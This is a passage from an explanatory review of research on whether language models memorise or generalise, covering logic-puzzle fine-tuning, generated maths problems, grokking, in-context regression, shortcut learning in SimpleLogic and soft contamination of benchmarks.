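This evidence is weaker than it looks because the near-perfect accuracy is itself a training score. The researchers measured each probe on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to, and each layer of Llama3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers. With more inputs than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels, much as the image networks fitted random ones. The lower accuracy on the original model does suggest that fine-tuning changed something, but only a test on new statements would show how much the probes had found. Even a high score on that test would show only that the information is present,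 and the model might not use it to answer.

### Training on wrong answers

In another experiment, the researchers made every training answer wrong by reversing the roles of a random number of people, at least one, in each puzzle. Llama3-8B still improved gradually on new puzzles over the epochs. Memorised answers cannot explain the gain, since all of them were wrong.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the roles that remained correct, but this can't be the full explanation. If the number of wrong roles in a five-person puzzle is equally likely to be anything from one to five, the average is three, so each role is right only 40% of the time. A model that learned to predict these labels person by person would tend to predict the wrong role.

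Some of the improvement could come from learning the answer format. The original Llama3-8B scored almost nothing on three-person puzzles when the prompt contained no solved example, although guessing among the eight possible answers would give 12.5%. Learning the format and then guessing would therefore raise its score. But the model also improved when the prompt included a solved example, which already shows the format, so this explanation is incomplete.

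GPT-4o-mini did not improve when fine-tuned on five-person puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it got worse on smaller puzzles. It did improve when no more than half of the answers were wrong. The benefit of entirely wrong answers therefore depended on the model, so it is poor evidence that fine-tuning on answers teaches reasoning in general. The improvement from partly wrong data is easier to accept because Du and colleagues found a similar effect in a small addition model. Before the model memorised the false totals in its training data, it gave the correct totals for almost all of those sums, having learned the rule from the other 95% of the data.

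Errors in the worked steps did less harm. GPT-4o-mini improved on new puzzles even when every training solution had one step taken from a different puzzle, or had all its steps in random order. It learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than with correct solutions, and shuffling the steps did more harm than replacing one. The final answers were still correct, so the model could have learned from those.

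Two later studies used solutions with wrong final answers. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), fine-tuning on such solutions from a stronger model can improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people. Kopiczko and colleagues found that a model trained on wrong solutions reached 29.3% on the science questions, compared with 23.4% for one trained on correct solutions from the same source. They suggest that the wrong solutions come from harder problems and are instructive even though they fail. Unlike a bare list of wrong roles, a long solution can contain many sound steps before its mistake.

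### Predicting which puzzles are memorised

Xie and colleagues tested whether one can tell in advance which puzzles a model may memorise and which it may reason about. They took the training puzzles that a model solved and labelled each one by whether the model also solved an altered version. They then trained a classifier on 80% of these puzzles and tested it on the rest, so its scores come from puzzles it had not seen, unlike those of the probes.

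The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen puzzle from one group above a randomly chosen puzzle from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On three-person puzzles, features such as word counts and text length gave an AUC of 0.629 for GPT-4o-mini trained on answers and 0.787 for the version trained on worked steps. For Llama3-8B, they gave 0.627, while a classifier that used the model's intermediate results instead reached 0.70.

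The classifier found some pattern, but not a clear rule. A model that reasons through the original puzzle but slips on the altered one is labelled "memorised", and slips are more likely on long or complicated puzzles. Since length was among the useful features, the classifier may partly predict difficulty rather than memorisation. Testing several altered versions of each puzzle, instead of one, would help to separate occasional slips from stored answers.

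### Later studies with separate generated test sets

In December 2025, Xie and colleagues published a version of the puzzle study with a second generator, which produces zebra puzzles. In these, the solver combines clues to work out which person goes with which house, pet or drink. They report the same mixture of memorisation and generalisation. *Logic-RL* (2025) uses their memorisation score to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement fine-tuning on Knights and Knaves puzzles.

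Other studies show that a fine-tuned model's score on fresh problems depends heavily on how those problems differ from the training set. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on planning problems. Each problem gives the permitted actions, a starting state and a goal, and the model must produce a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They generated 40,000 problems from ten domains, such as ferrying cars and stacking blocks, removed duplicates, and used four fifths of the rest for fine-tuning and one fifth for validation. A checking program accepted 82.9% of the model's plans for 1,000 held-out problems from the same domains, but none of its plans for 500 problems from two new domains.

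After 500 failures and no successes, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate on that mix of problems is below about 0.6%. The prompt stated the rules of each new domain, so the model had all the information it needed. It had evidently learned to solve problems in the ten training domains without learning to plan from stated rules. In a further experiment, Belcamino and colleagues trained a model on problems in which meaningless symbols replaced the names of actions and objects, and success on held-out problems dropped sharply. This suggests a reliance on familiar names, but the symbols also changed from one problem to the next, which would make the domains harder to learn anyway.

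Changing only the size of a problem can cause failure. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports tests on block-stacking problems with more blocks than in training. Success dropped with six blocks and was near zero with ten. The Knights and Knaves models did better when the size changed, perhaps because an extra person adds only one role to the answer, while an extra block can lengthen the plan, which fails if any move is invalid.

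A fine-tuned model can also fail on new puzzles of exactly the kind it trained on. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 very hard Sudokus with about 56 blank cells each, solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. With the same procedure on Sudokus with one or two blanks, the model solved more than 99% of the puzzles in at least one attempt. A thousand hard puzzles were enough to train a network designed for this kind of deduction. With about a thousandth of the parameters, it solved 96.54% of the test puzzles with one answer each.

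The broadest gains come from ArgGYM, the set of argument tasks by Deveci and colleagues. In some tasks, the model must work out which claims stand once all objections have been weighed. In others, it must find a change that would defeat or defend a claim, and a program accepts any change that has the required effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on newly generated problems, rewarding attempts that the program accepted. They used 82 combinations of task and level, all from the first 12 of the 15 levels.

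On 1,440 held-out problems, success rose from 20.4% to 53.3%:

| Held-out problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Constructing a change | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysing a state of the argument | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Levels 1–12, combinations not used in training | 15.5% | 45.2% |
| Levels 13–15, not used in training | 6.2% | 38.4% |

Deveci and colleagues used two test sets. The original model's scores on the first had influenced their choice of training tasks, so they made the second their main test. The gains were almost the same, 31.8 and 32.9 points, which suggests that using the first set to choose tasks did little harm.

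Improvement on unpractised combinations and levels is a stronger sign of generalisation than improvement on an ordinary fresh sample, but all the problems share one formal system and one family of generators. On thirteen outside benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 5.4. The largest gain, on graduate science questions, shrank to 1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, when the comparison covered only questions where neither model's answer was cut off at the length limit. Training didn't help with one kind of problem that the model had hardly ever solved before. Only one of 2,480 training attempts at it earned a reward, and the trained model solved no test problem of that kind. All these results come from one model and one training run, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

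### Generalising from facts learned by rote

In the puzzle experiments, memorisation and generalisation increased together, which leaves open whether one helped the other. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separated them into two stages. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as that between a person and their mother. In the first stage, the model learned each pair with a meaningless token between the names, so the text gave no clue to the relation. In the second, they fine-tuned it on some of the same pairs with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

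The model then answered the question for pairs that had appeared only with the meaningless token. It also answered reworded questions and questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. More repetition in the first stage led to better results in the second, as these figures for 100 invented books and authors show. The second stage used 50 of the pairs and one wording.

| Passes in the first stage | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy, trained wording | Accuracy, new wordings |
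|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The large jump between three and six passes is unsurprising, since after three passes the model had not yet learned half of the pairs. Recall was already perfect after six passes, yet continuing to 20 raised accuracy on new wordings from 89% to 98%. After 20 passes, a second stage with a single pair and a single question was enough to bring accuracy on new wordings to 76%, although this stage took eight passes instead of one. Memorising the pairs without any token between them did not work, so the token seems to have served as a placeholder for the relation until the model learned its meaning in the second stage.

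This is generalisation to new questions about stored facts, which differs from solving a fresh puzzle. A model cannot work out who an invented person's mother is from the person's name, so it must have memorised the answer. Testing it on new invented people would therefore not measure this kind of generalisation. The study shows that a model can use flexibly what it learned by rote, but not that memorising puzzle answers teaches a model to solve puzzles.

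Results were weaker when the questions required more than recall. After training on some reversed pairs, the model could name the child of a given mother in 26% of the remaining cases, up from none. Wu and colleagues also tested questions that combine two facts, such as where a certain person's child studied. Accuracy was 14% without the rote stage, was still 14% after 5, 10 and 15 passes, and rose to 36% after 20. With both facts written in the prompt, the model answered 95% of these questions correctly.

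## Experiments on models trained from scratch on generated data

Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini were pretrained on a large part of the public web before they were fine-tuned on Knights and Knaves. The puzzles are decades old, so the pretraining data probably included some, and outsiders cannot check how many. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, see this as a problem for any experiment that starts from a pretrained model. Even if a test question never leaked, the pretraining data may have included the same problem with different numbers, and the model may have memorised its template.

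"Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1" describes models trained from scratch only on problems from its own generator, iGSM. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, too few to train a model from scratch, and variations written by GPT-4 might cover only a small number of solution templates. iGSM has neither limit.

### How iGSM makes a word problem

The generator starts from a hierarchy, such as habitats that contain animals that contain organs. It picks a few items at each level and links them. Each link is a quantity, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The generator then randomly chooses which other quantities each one depends on. The result is a *dependency graph*, in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones computed from it. Finally, the generator writes one English sentence for each quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.

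*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example problem. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

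| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per salt marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 18 + 21 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. No sentence mentions organs per manatee, so the model needs to have learned from other problems that ilea and salivary glands are organs. The training data includes worked solutions like this one, with only the steps needed to answer the question.

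This problem takes five operations. Problems in the medium training set take up to 15, and those in the hard set take up to 21. To count templates, Ye and colleagues took the written solutions, set every number to 0, and replaced each quantity with its type (stated in the problem or implied by the hierarchy). They estimate at least 7 billion templates for medium problems with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for hard problems with 21.

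The program splits the data by template. It computes a hash of each template and takes the remainder after division by 23. Templates with a remainder below 17 go into the training set and the rest into the test set, so no test problem shares a template with any training problem.

### Why stored templates cannot explain the results

A version of GPT-2 with about 124 million parameters solved 99% of new problems that had as many operations as those in training. A solution counted only if every step was right. Accuracy fell on longer problems. A model trained on problems with up to 15 operations solved about 77% of those with 23, and one trained on problems with up to 21 solved about 84% of those with 32.

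At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, a model of this size can store about 450 million bits, or one bit for every 16 of the 7 billion medium templates. It was trained on about 51 million problems (100,000 batches of 512), which covered fewer than 1% of those templates. A few common templates could still make up most of the problems, but because of the hash split, a stored template never matches a test problem. The model also could not have copied a whole solution to the longer problems, since every training solution was shorter.

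The split does not rule out a shortcut that works on every template the generator can produce. To find out what the model was doing, Ye and colleagues trained probes on its internal state. Unlike the probes of fine-tuned models described earlier, these were tested on problems they had not been fitted to. Before the model wrote its first step, a probe predicted which quantities the solution would need, with 99.8% accuracy on problems needing 15 operations and 94.7% on those needing 23. Other probes identified which quantities depended on which, even where this was irrelevant to the question.

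The probes also predicted many of the model's mistakes. When the researchers changed the question at the end of a problem, the model sometimes computed quantities it did not need. In the medium set, before the model began its solution, the probes had wrongly marked 51% to 68% of these quantities as necessary, although they were right about roughly 95% of quantities overall. This overlap in errors is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model used the information, but it is still a correlation.

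### A second look at iGSM

Ye and colleagues also argued that the model plans ahead, because its solutions almost never contained an unnecessary step. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training solutions didn't contain unnecessary steps either. When Puduppully and colleagues trained on solutions that computed everything in the problem, the model usually computed everything too, even when some of it wasn't needed for the answer.

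The researchers also found that every training question from the generator asks about the last quantity in the chain, the one that nothing else depends on. A model that always works towards the end of the chain therefore looks as if it is selecting what the question needs. When they asked about a different quantity, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the unnecessary steps led towards the original end of the chain. Even in the harder version, though, about 90% of the correct solutions had no unnecessary steps, so the model had apparently learned some ability to select what the question needs, as well as the habit of working towards the end of the chain.

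When Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training, they got weaker results on longer problems. At 23 operations, their main model solved 39.7% of the problems with every step valid, compared with the 77% that Ye and colleagues reported. It gave the right final answer to 58.0% of the problems, while a second run with the same settings did so for 47.3%. Nearly a third of the main model's correct answers at this length included invalid steps. Sometimes the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, or multiplied a mistake by zero. A test that checks only final answers would have counted all of these as successes.

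Another of their models was trained on worked solutions from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid worked solution, yet it answered 82% of new problems correctly. Most of those problems were short. It correctly answered nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, where always answering 0 would score about 15%. An average over a fresh sample can hide a failure like this if the generator produces mostly easy problems.

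### Grokking

A model's score on unseen instances can change completely later in training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. One table gave x divided by y modulo 97 and had 9,312 entries, half for training and half for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn everything about the number from the equations.

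Accuracy on the training entries rose close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Testing the network at 10,000 steps would have shown almost perfect recall and hardly any generalisation. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the networks to generalise. When they trained on more of the table, the two accuracies rose closer together in time. On some operations, the networks never generalised within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised, even with 95% of the table in training.

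Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It had one layer and trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers a and b by adding their angles. For each possible answer c, it then computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

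which is 1 for the right answer and less for every other. With a single clock and k = 1, an answer that is off by one would still get 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network uses five clocks that turn at different speeds (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

To check this, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies increased the error significantly, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

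They could then follow the circuit through training. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, the clock circuit grew steadily but the error on unseen sums stayed flat, so testing on those sums did not reveal that a general procedure was forming. The error dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

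Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to *weight decay*, which steadily pulls all parameters towards zero. This favours the clock circuit because it needs smaller parameters than the memorised table. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, although the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes a related explanation in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete. This explanation correctly predicted that a network can also lose its ability to generalise, or acquire it only in part.

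*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks very similar to Nanda's often solve the same task by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the sets together identify the right one. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that grok modular multiplication use logarithms to turn it into addition. So a perfect score on unseen entries can show that a network has some general procedure for the table, but not which one.

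### Stored tasks and the general solution

Language models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. This is called *in-context learning*. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether a model that does this has learned a general method or only recognises tasks from its training.

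Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each a random list x and a value y = w·x plus some noise, and the model has to predict each y from the examples before it. During training, every prompt used one of M fixed tasks with newly drawn examples. We can write down the best possible predictor for a model that knows only these M tasks and for one that can handle any task.

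The first compares the examples with each stored task and averages the stored tasks, giving more weight to those that fit:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the inner sum runs over the examples. The second is ridge regression, a standard method that solves for w directly from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example lists and I is the identity matrix.

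Telling which of these a model has learned requires new tasks drawn from the full distribution, not just new prompts. Ridge regression is the best possible method on those tasks. On new prompts from the M training tasks, the predictor that stored those tasks does better than ridge regression, because it considers only the M values of w used in training.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the predictor with stored tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same tasks reversed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Just below this threshold, it made the model more like the predictor with stored tasks. Above it, further training made the model more like ridge regression, even though storing the tasks would still have given a lower training error.

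The threshold depends on the set-up. For a smaller model it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, and stronger weight decay lowered it.

Later work found that the shift can be partial or temporary. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), models trained on more than about 256 random processes memorised only some of them, and the trend suggests that they would memorise none above about 5,000. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied regression and two other kinds of task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). With an intermediate number of training tasks, their models first behaved like the general predictor and then, with more training, like the memoriser, which is the reverse of grokking. They attribute this to a trade-off between error and complexity, in which the model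 learns the general solution first because it is simpler, but memorising eventually gives a lower training error.

New tasks may also come from too narrow a range to reveal a specialised model. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each regression task as a direction in ten dimensions and trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks within it but worse on tasks outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did well in every direction. At 120 degrees, the training range already includes about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, so few are left to generalise to, but some of those are almost 60 degrees from anything in training.

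### From small models to fine-tuned large ones

Some of these findings carry over to larger models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found the clock method in three mid-sized models trained on ordinary text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a later result in which Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers put iGSM problems with up to 10 operations into the pretraining data of a billion-parameter model. The model solved new problems, including some longer than any in training, but its accuracy fell quickly as the problems became more complex.

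The numbers from these experiments do not apply directly to fine-tuned language models. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one task in a large body of text, so nobody can say whether a given fine-tuning set is above or below a threshold like theirs. Nanda's network also trained for far longer, needing more than 9,000 passes through its data before its score on unseen sums improved, whereas the models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned had at most 50. Grokking of that kind is therefore unlikely to explain the gains on Knights and Knaves.

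The biggest difference from fine-tuning is the starting point. A network trained from scratch has to learn its whole procedure from the generated examples, whereas a pretrained model may already have most of one, and fine-tuning on a thousand puzzles may only teach it when to use it. Experiments on networks trained from scratch can therefore show that a network is able to learn a general procedure from generated data, but not how much of a fine-tuned model's score comes from fine-tuning.

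## Experiments in which models pass on fresh samples without a general procedure

High accuracy on a fresh sample rules out stored answers but not shortcuts. A hypothetical example is a model that always marks the last speaker as a knave because of a quirk in the puzzle generator, which a careful programmer could remove. Some real shortcuts are much harder to remove because they come from the logic of the problems.

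### A logic problem that a network can solve exactly

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied SimpleLogic, a class of small logic problems. Each problem lists some facts about a person, some if-then rules and a question. Suppose Alice is kind and calm. If she is kind and calm, she is patient, and if she is patient, she is wise. The answer to "Is Alice wise?" is yes, and the proof takes two steps, so the problem has a depth of two. Anything that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

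The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, rules with one to three conditions, and depths from zero to six. The wording is fixed and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter, so a solver needs only logic.

A general procedure called forward chaining solves every SimpleLogic problem. It starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues set the parameters of BERT, an early language model from Google, by hand so that it carries out this procedure. The first layer sorts the input, and each later layer applies the rules once. The 12-layer version can handle proofs of up to ten steps, and it solved all the SimpleLogic problems, so if a trained BERT fails on them, the cause is not a lack of capacity.

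### Two ways to draw the same problems

If the researchers had drawn every possible problem with equal probability, more than 99.99% of the draws would have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so they used two other methods.

Rule-first sampling sets the number of adjectives, facts and rules in a problem, draws them at random, and then computes by forward chaining whether the answer is true or false. Label-first sampling first labels each adjective as true or false of the person, and then draws facts and rules that fit those labels. Both methods can produce every problem in the class, but they produce some problems more often than others.

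Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 for each depth, and trained a separate BERT on each set. These are its accuracies on new problems, where flipping a coin would score 50%:

| Training | Test | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
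| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

The rule-first model solved 95.5% of the deepest problems in an ordinary fresh sample, but 57.3% of label-first problems of the same depth. The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned forward chaining would have done equally well on both.

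Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn to reason. However, the rule-first model may have learned to chain a few steps and relied on statistical patterns for longer proofs, since its accuracy on label-first problems barely fell up to depth two and then declined gradually. This explanation fits the label-first model less well, because its accuracy on rule-first problems was already close to chance at depth two.

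Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this failure. A BERT trained on the mixture scored 95.6% at depth six on new problems from the mixture. When the researchers altered label-first sampling slightly, so that a true answer tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2%. Combining two generators gives a broader generative process, but that process still has patterns of its own. Training on the second generator's problems also means that generator can no longer be used to expose shortcuts.

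### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can make new statements provable, but it can't invalidate an existing proof, so the answer tends to be "true" more often in problems with more rules. Among rule-first problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model that answered "true" whenever it counted 80 rules could therefore be right on more than nine in ten of those problems without using the rules' content.

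The same tendency appears in label-first problems and would appear even if every possible problem were equally likely, so it isn't the result of a mistake in the generator. But its exact form depends on how the problems are drawn, so a model that has fitted it on problems drawn one way will misjudge problems drawn another way.

To test whether BERT used this pattern, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until true and false answers were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. On the balanced problems, the original rule-first model's accuracy at depth six dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%. A new model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% on label-first problems of that depth, up from 57.3% for the original model. Most of the gap therefore remained after this one shortcut was removed.

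Removing all the shortcuts is impractical. The number of facts also predicts the answer, and so does the average length of the rules, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Combinations of features predict it better still. In rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are true. This rises to 97.5% if the average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. Balancing that last group would take at least 55 times as many problems as the researchers wanted to keep. Balancing the rule count alone had already taken ten times as many.

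### Training on single proof steps

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and found the same failure. Their BERT trained on rule-first problems scored 50.0% on label-first problems of depth six. They then used BART, a model of similar size that can also write text, to test whether learning from proofs instead of bare answers would prevent the shortcuts.

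One version learned to write out the whole proof before the verdict, but this did not help. After training on rule-first problems, it scored 63.4% on label-first problems of depth six and only 78.1% on new rule-first problems.

The other version learned only to name the next rule to apply, or to declare the answer true or false when it had finished. A separate program applied the chosen rule, added the conclusion to the facts, and gave BART the updated problem. This system scored at least 99.8% overall for every combination of training and test process. The version trained on rule-first problems solved every depth-six label-first problem in the test.

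The single steps probably worked because they made the shortcut useless for most of what the model had to learn. The number of rules helps to predict whether the answer is true, but is of very little help in predicting which rule applies next. The result shows only a limited amount about the model, though, because the program keeps track of the facts, repeats the loop and rejects rules that don't apply. BART itself had to learn only one step of the general procedure, and it still made mistakes in fewer than 1% of proofs. It sometimes left out one of a rule's conditions, or replaced a word with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless".

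The failure of the whole-proof version matters more for ordinary fine-tuning, where the model usually has to write a complete solution without help. But BART is a small model that can't reliably solve new problems even when they are generated the same way as its training problems, so it is a poor guide to how larger models learn from worked solutions.

### Training data that matches the test in meaning

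Modern language models train on so much text that some of it may teach the solution to a test problem without containing the problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such a text a *semantic duplicate* of the problem, and they call training on semantic duplicates *soft contamination*.

One example comes from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In a training example, the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same, so the same short algorithm solves both.

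The researchers searched Olmo 3's training data, which the model's developers publish. They took 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each test problem, a language model judged whether some of the most similar training texts were duplicates of it, and a stronger model then checked the pairs it had flagged.

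They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of a set of CodeForces competitive programming problems. When they checked the first judge by hand on 190 pairs, it had missed many real duplicates and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over hundreds of texts per problem. But for MBPP, checking only the closest matches turned up a duplicate for about 90% of the exercises, far more than false alarms at that rate could produce.

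Some of this may not count as contamination. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. Recognising that an algorithm learned from one exercise solves another is a useful skill that programming courses are designed to teach.

Developers' standard filters for keeping test problems out of training data look for shared strings of text, so they miss nearly all of these pairs. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' published methods, the best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.87%. For MBPP, the combined figure was 0.57%. The search also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of zebra puzzles, had been copied into Olmo 3's reinforcement fine-tuning data. The developers have since corrected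 this error.

Some developers now also screen training tasks for similarity in meaning to test problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check combined searches for shared text and near-duplicates with a comparison of meaning.

### Gains on the half that was left out

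Spiesberger and colleagues measured how semantic duplicates affect scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. Their clearest results come from MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. A program builds a tree of facts about two suspects, and a language model turns the tree into a story. Because this process generates all the mysteries, the half that was not duplicated is an ordinary fresh sample.

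The researchers made semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing the facts about the innocent suspect. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for training. The control was TrueDetective, a separate set of mysteries.

| Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Other half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
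| New stories from the same trees | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| New stories with the innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| Similar texts from Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |

Accuracy on the other half rose by more than 20 points, with a generalisation gap of less than one point, but accuracy on TrueDetective did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the gains extend to new problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The result would have looked excellent if judged by a fresh sample alone. Texts on similar topics that were not duplicates brought almost no gain, so general practice with the subject was not enough.

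One plausible explanation is that the model learned how MuSR mysteries work. The generator builds each story from a tree based on means, motive and opportunity, so a model can check each suspect for all three and compare the results. This is a sensible way to solve any story from the generator, but it may not help with a mystery that somebody wrote without such a tree.

The evidence that the generalisation was shallow is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. If the test is far too hard for the model, a modest improvement in reasoning might not show up. Spiesberger and colleagues describe the flat score as only weak evidence against transfer.

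The other two benchmarks gave different results. Training on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%, and accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of programming exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Because the gain transferred to a related benchmark, the generalisation was not shallow by the researchers' own definition. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on the duplicated half of MBPP to 63.0% but left the other half almost unchanged at 48.8%, which looks much more like memorisation. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one version, with the clues reordered and reworded and the categories replaced, lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Those figures are hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles had been in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

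### Gains at realistic rates

To test a more realistic case than a fine-tuning set made up only of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated how common duplicates are in practice. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP exercise, about 40% were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. They then fine-tuned three models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries.

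After ten passes through the data, these were the accuracies on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in training:

| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

The gain is less certain for Olmo 3 than for the two Qwen models. The two versions did not differ after five passes, and more than half of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data got worse.

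The "realistic" rate comes from short Python exercises, which are very common in training data. The researchers found no semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the natural rate for MuSR was apparently close to zero. They also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so a twentieth of the training examples were MuSR mysteries. The experiment therefore shows how much a benchmark score could rise if the benchmark's problems were as common in training data as easy programming exercises.

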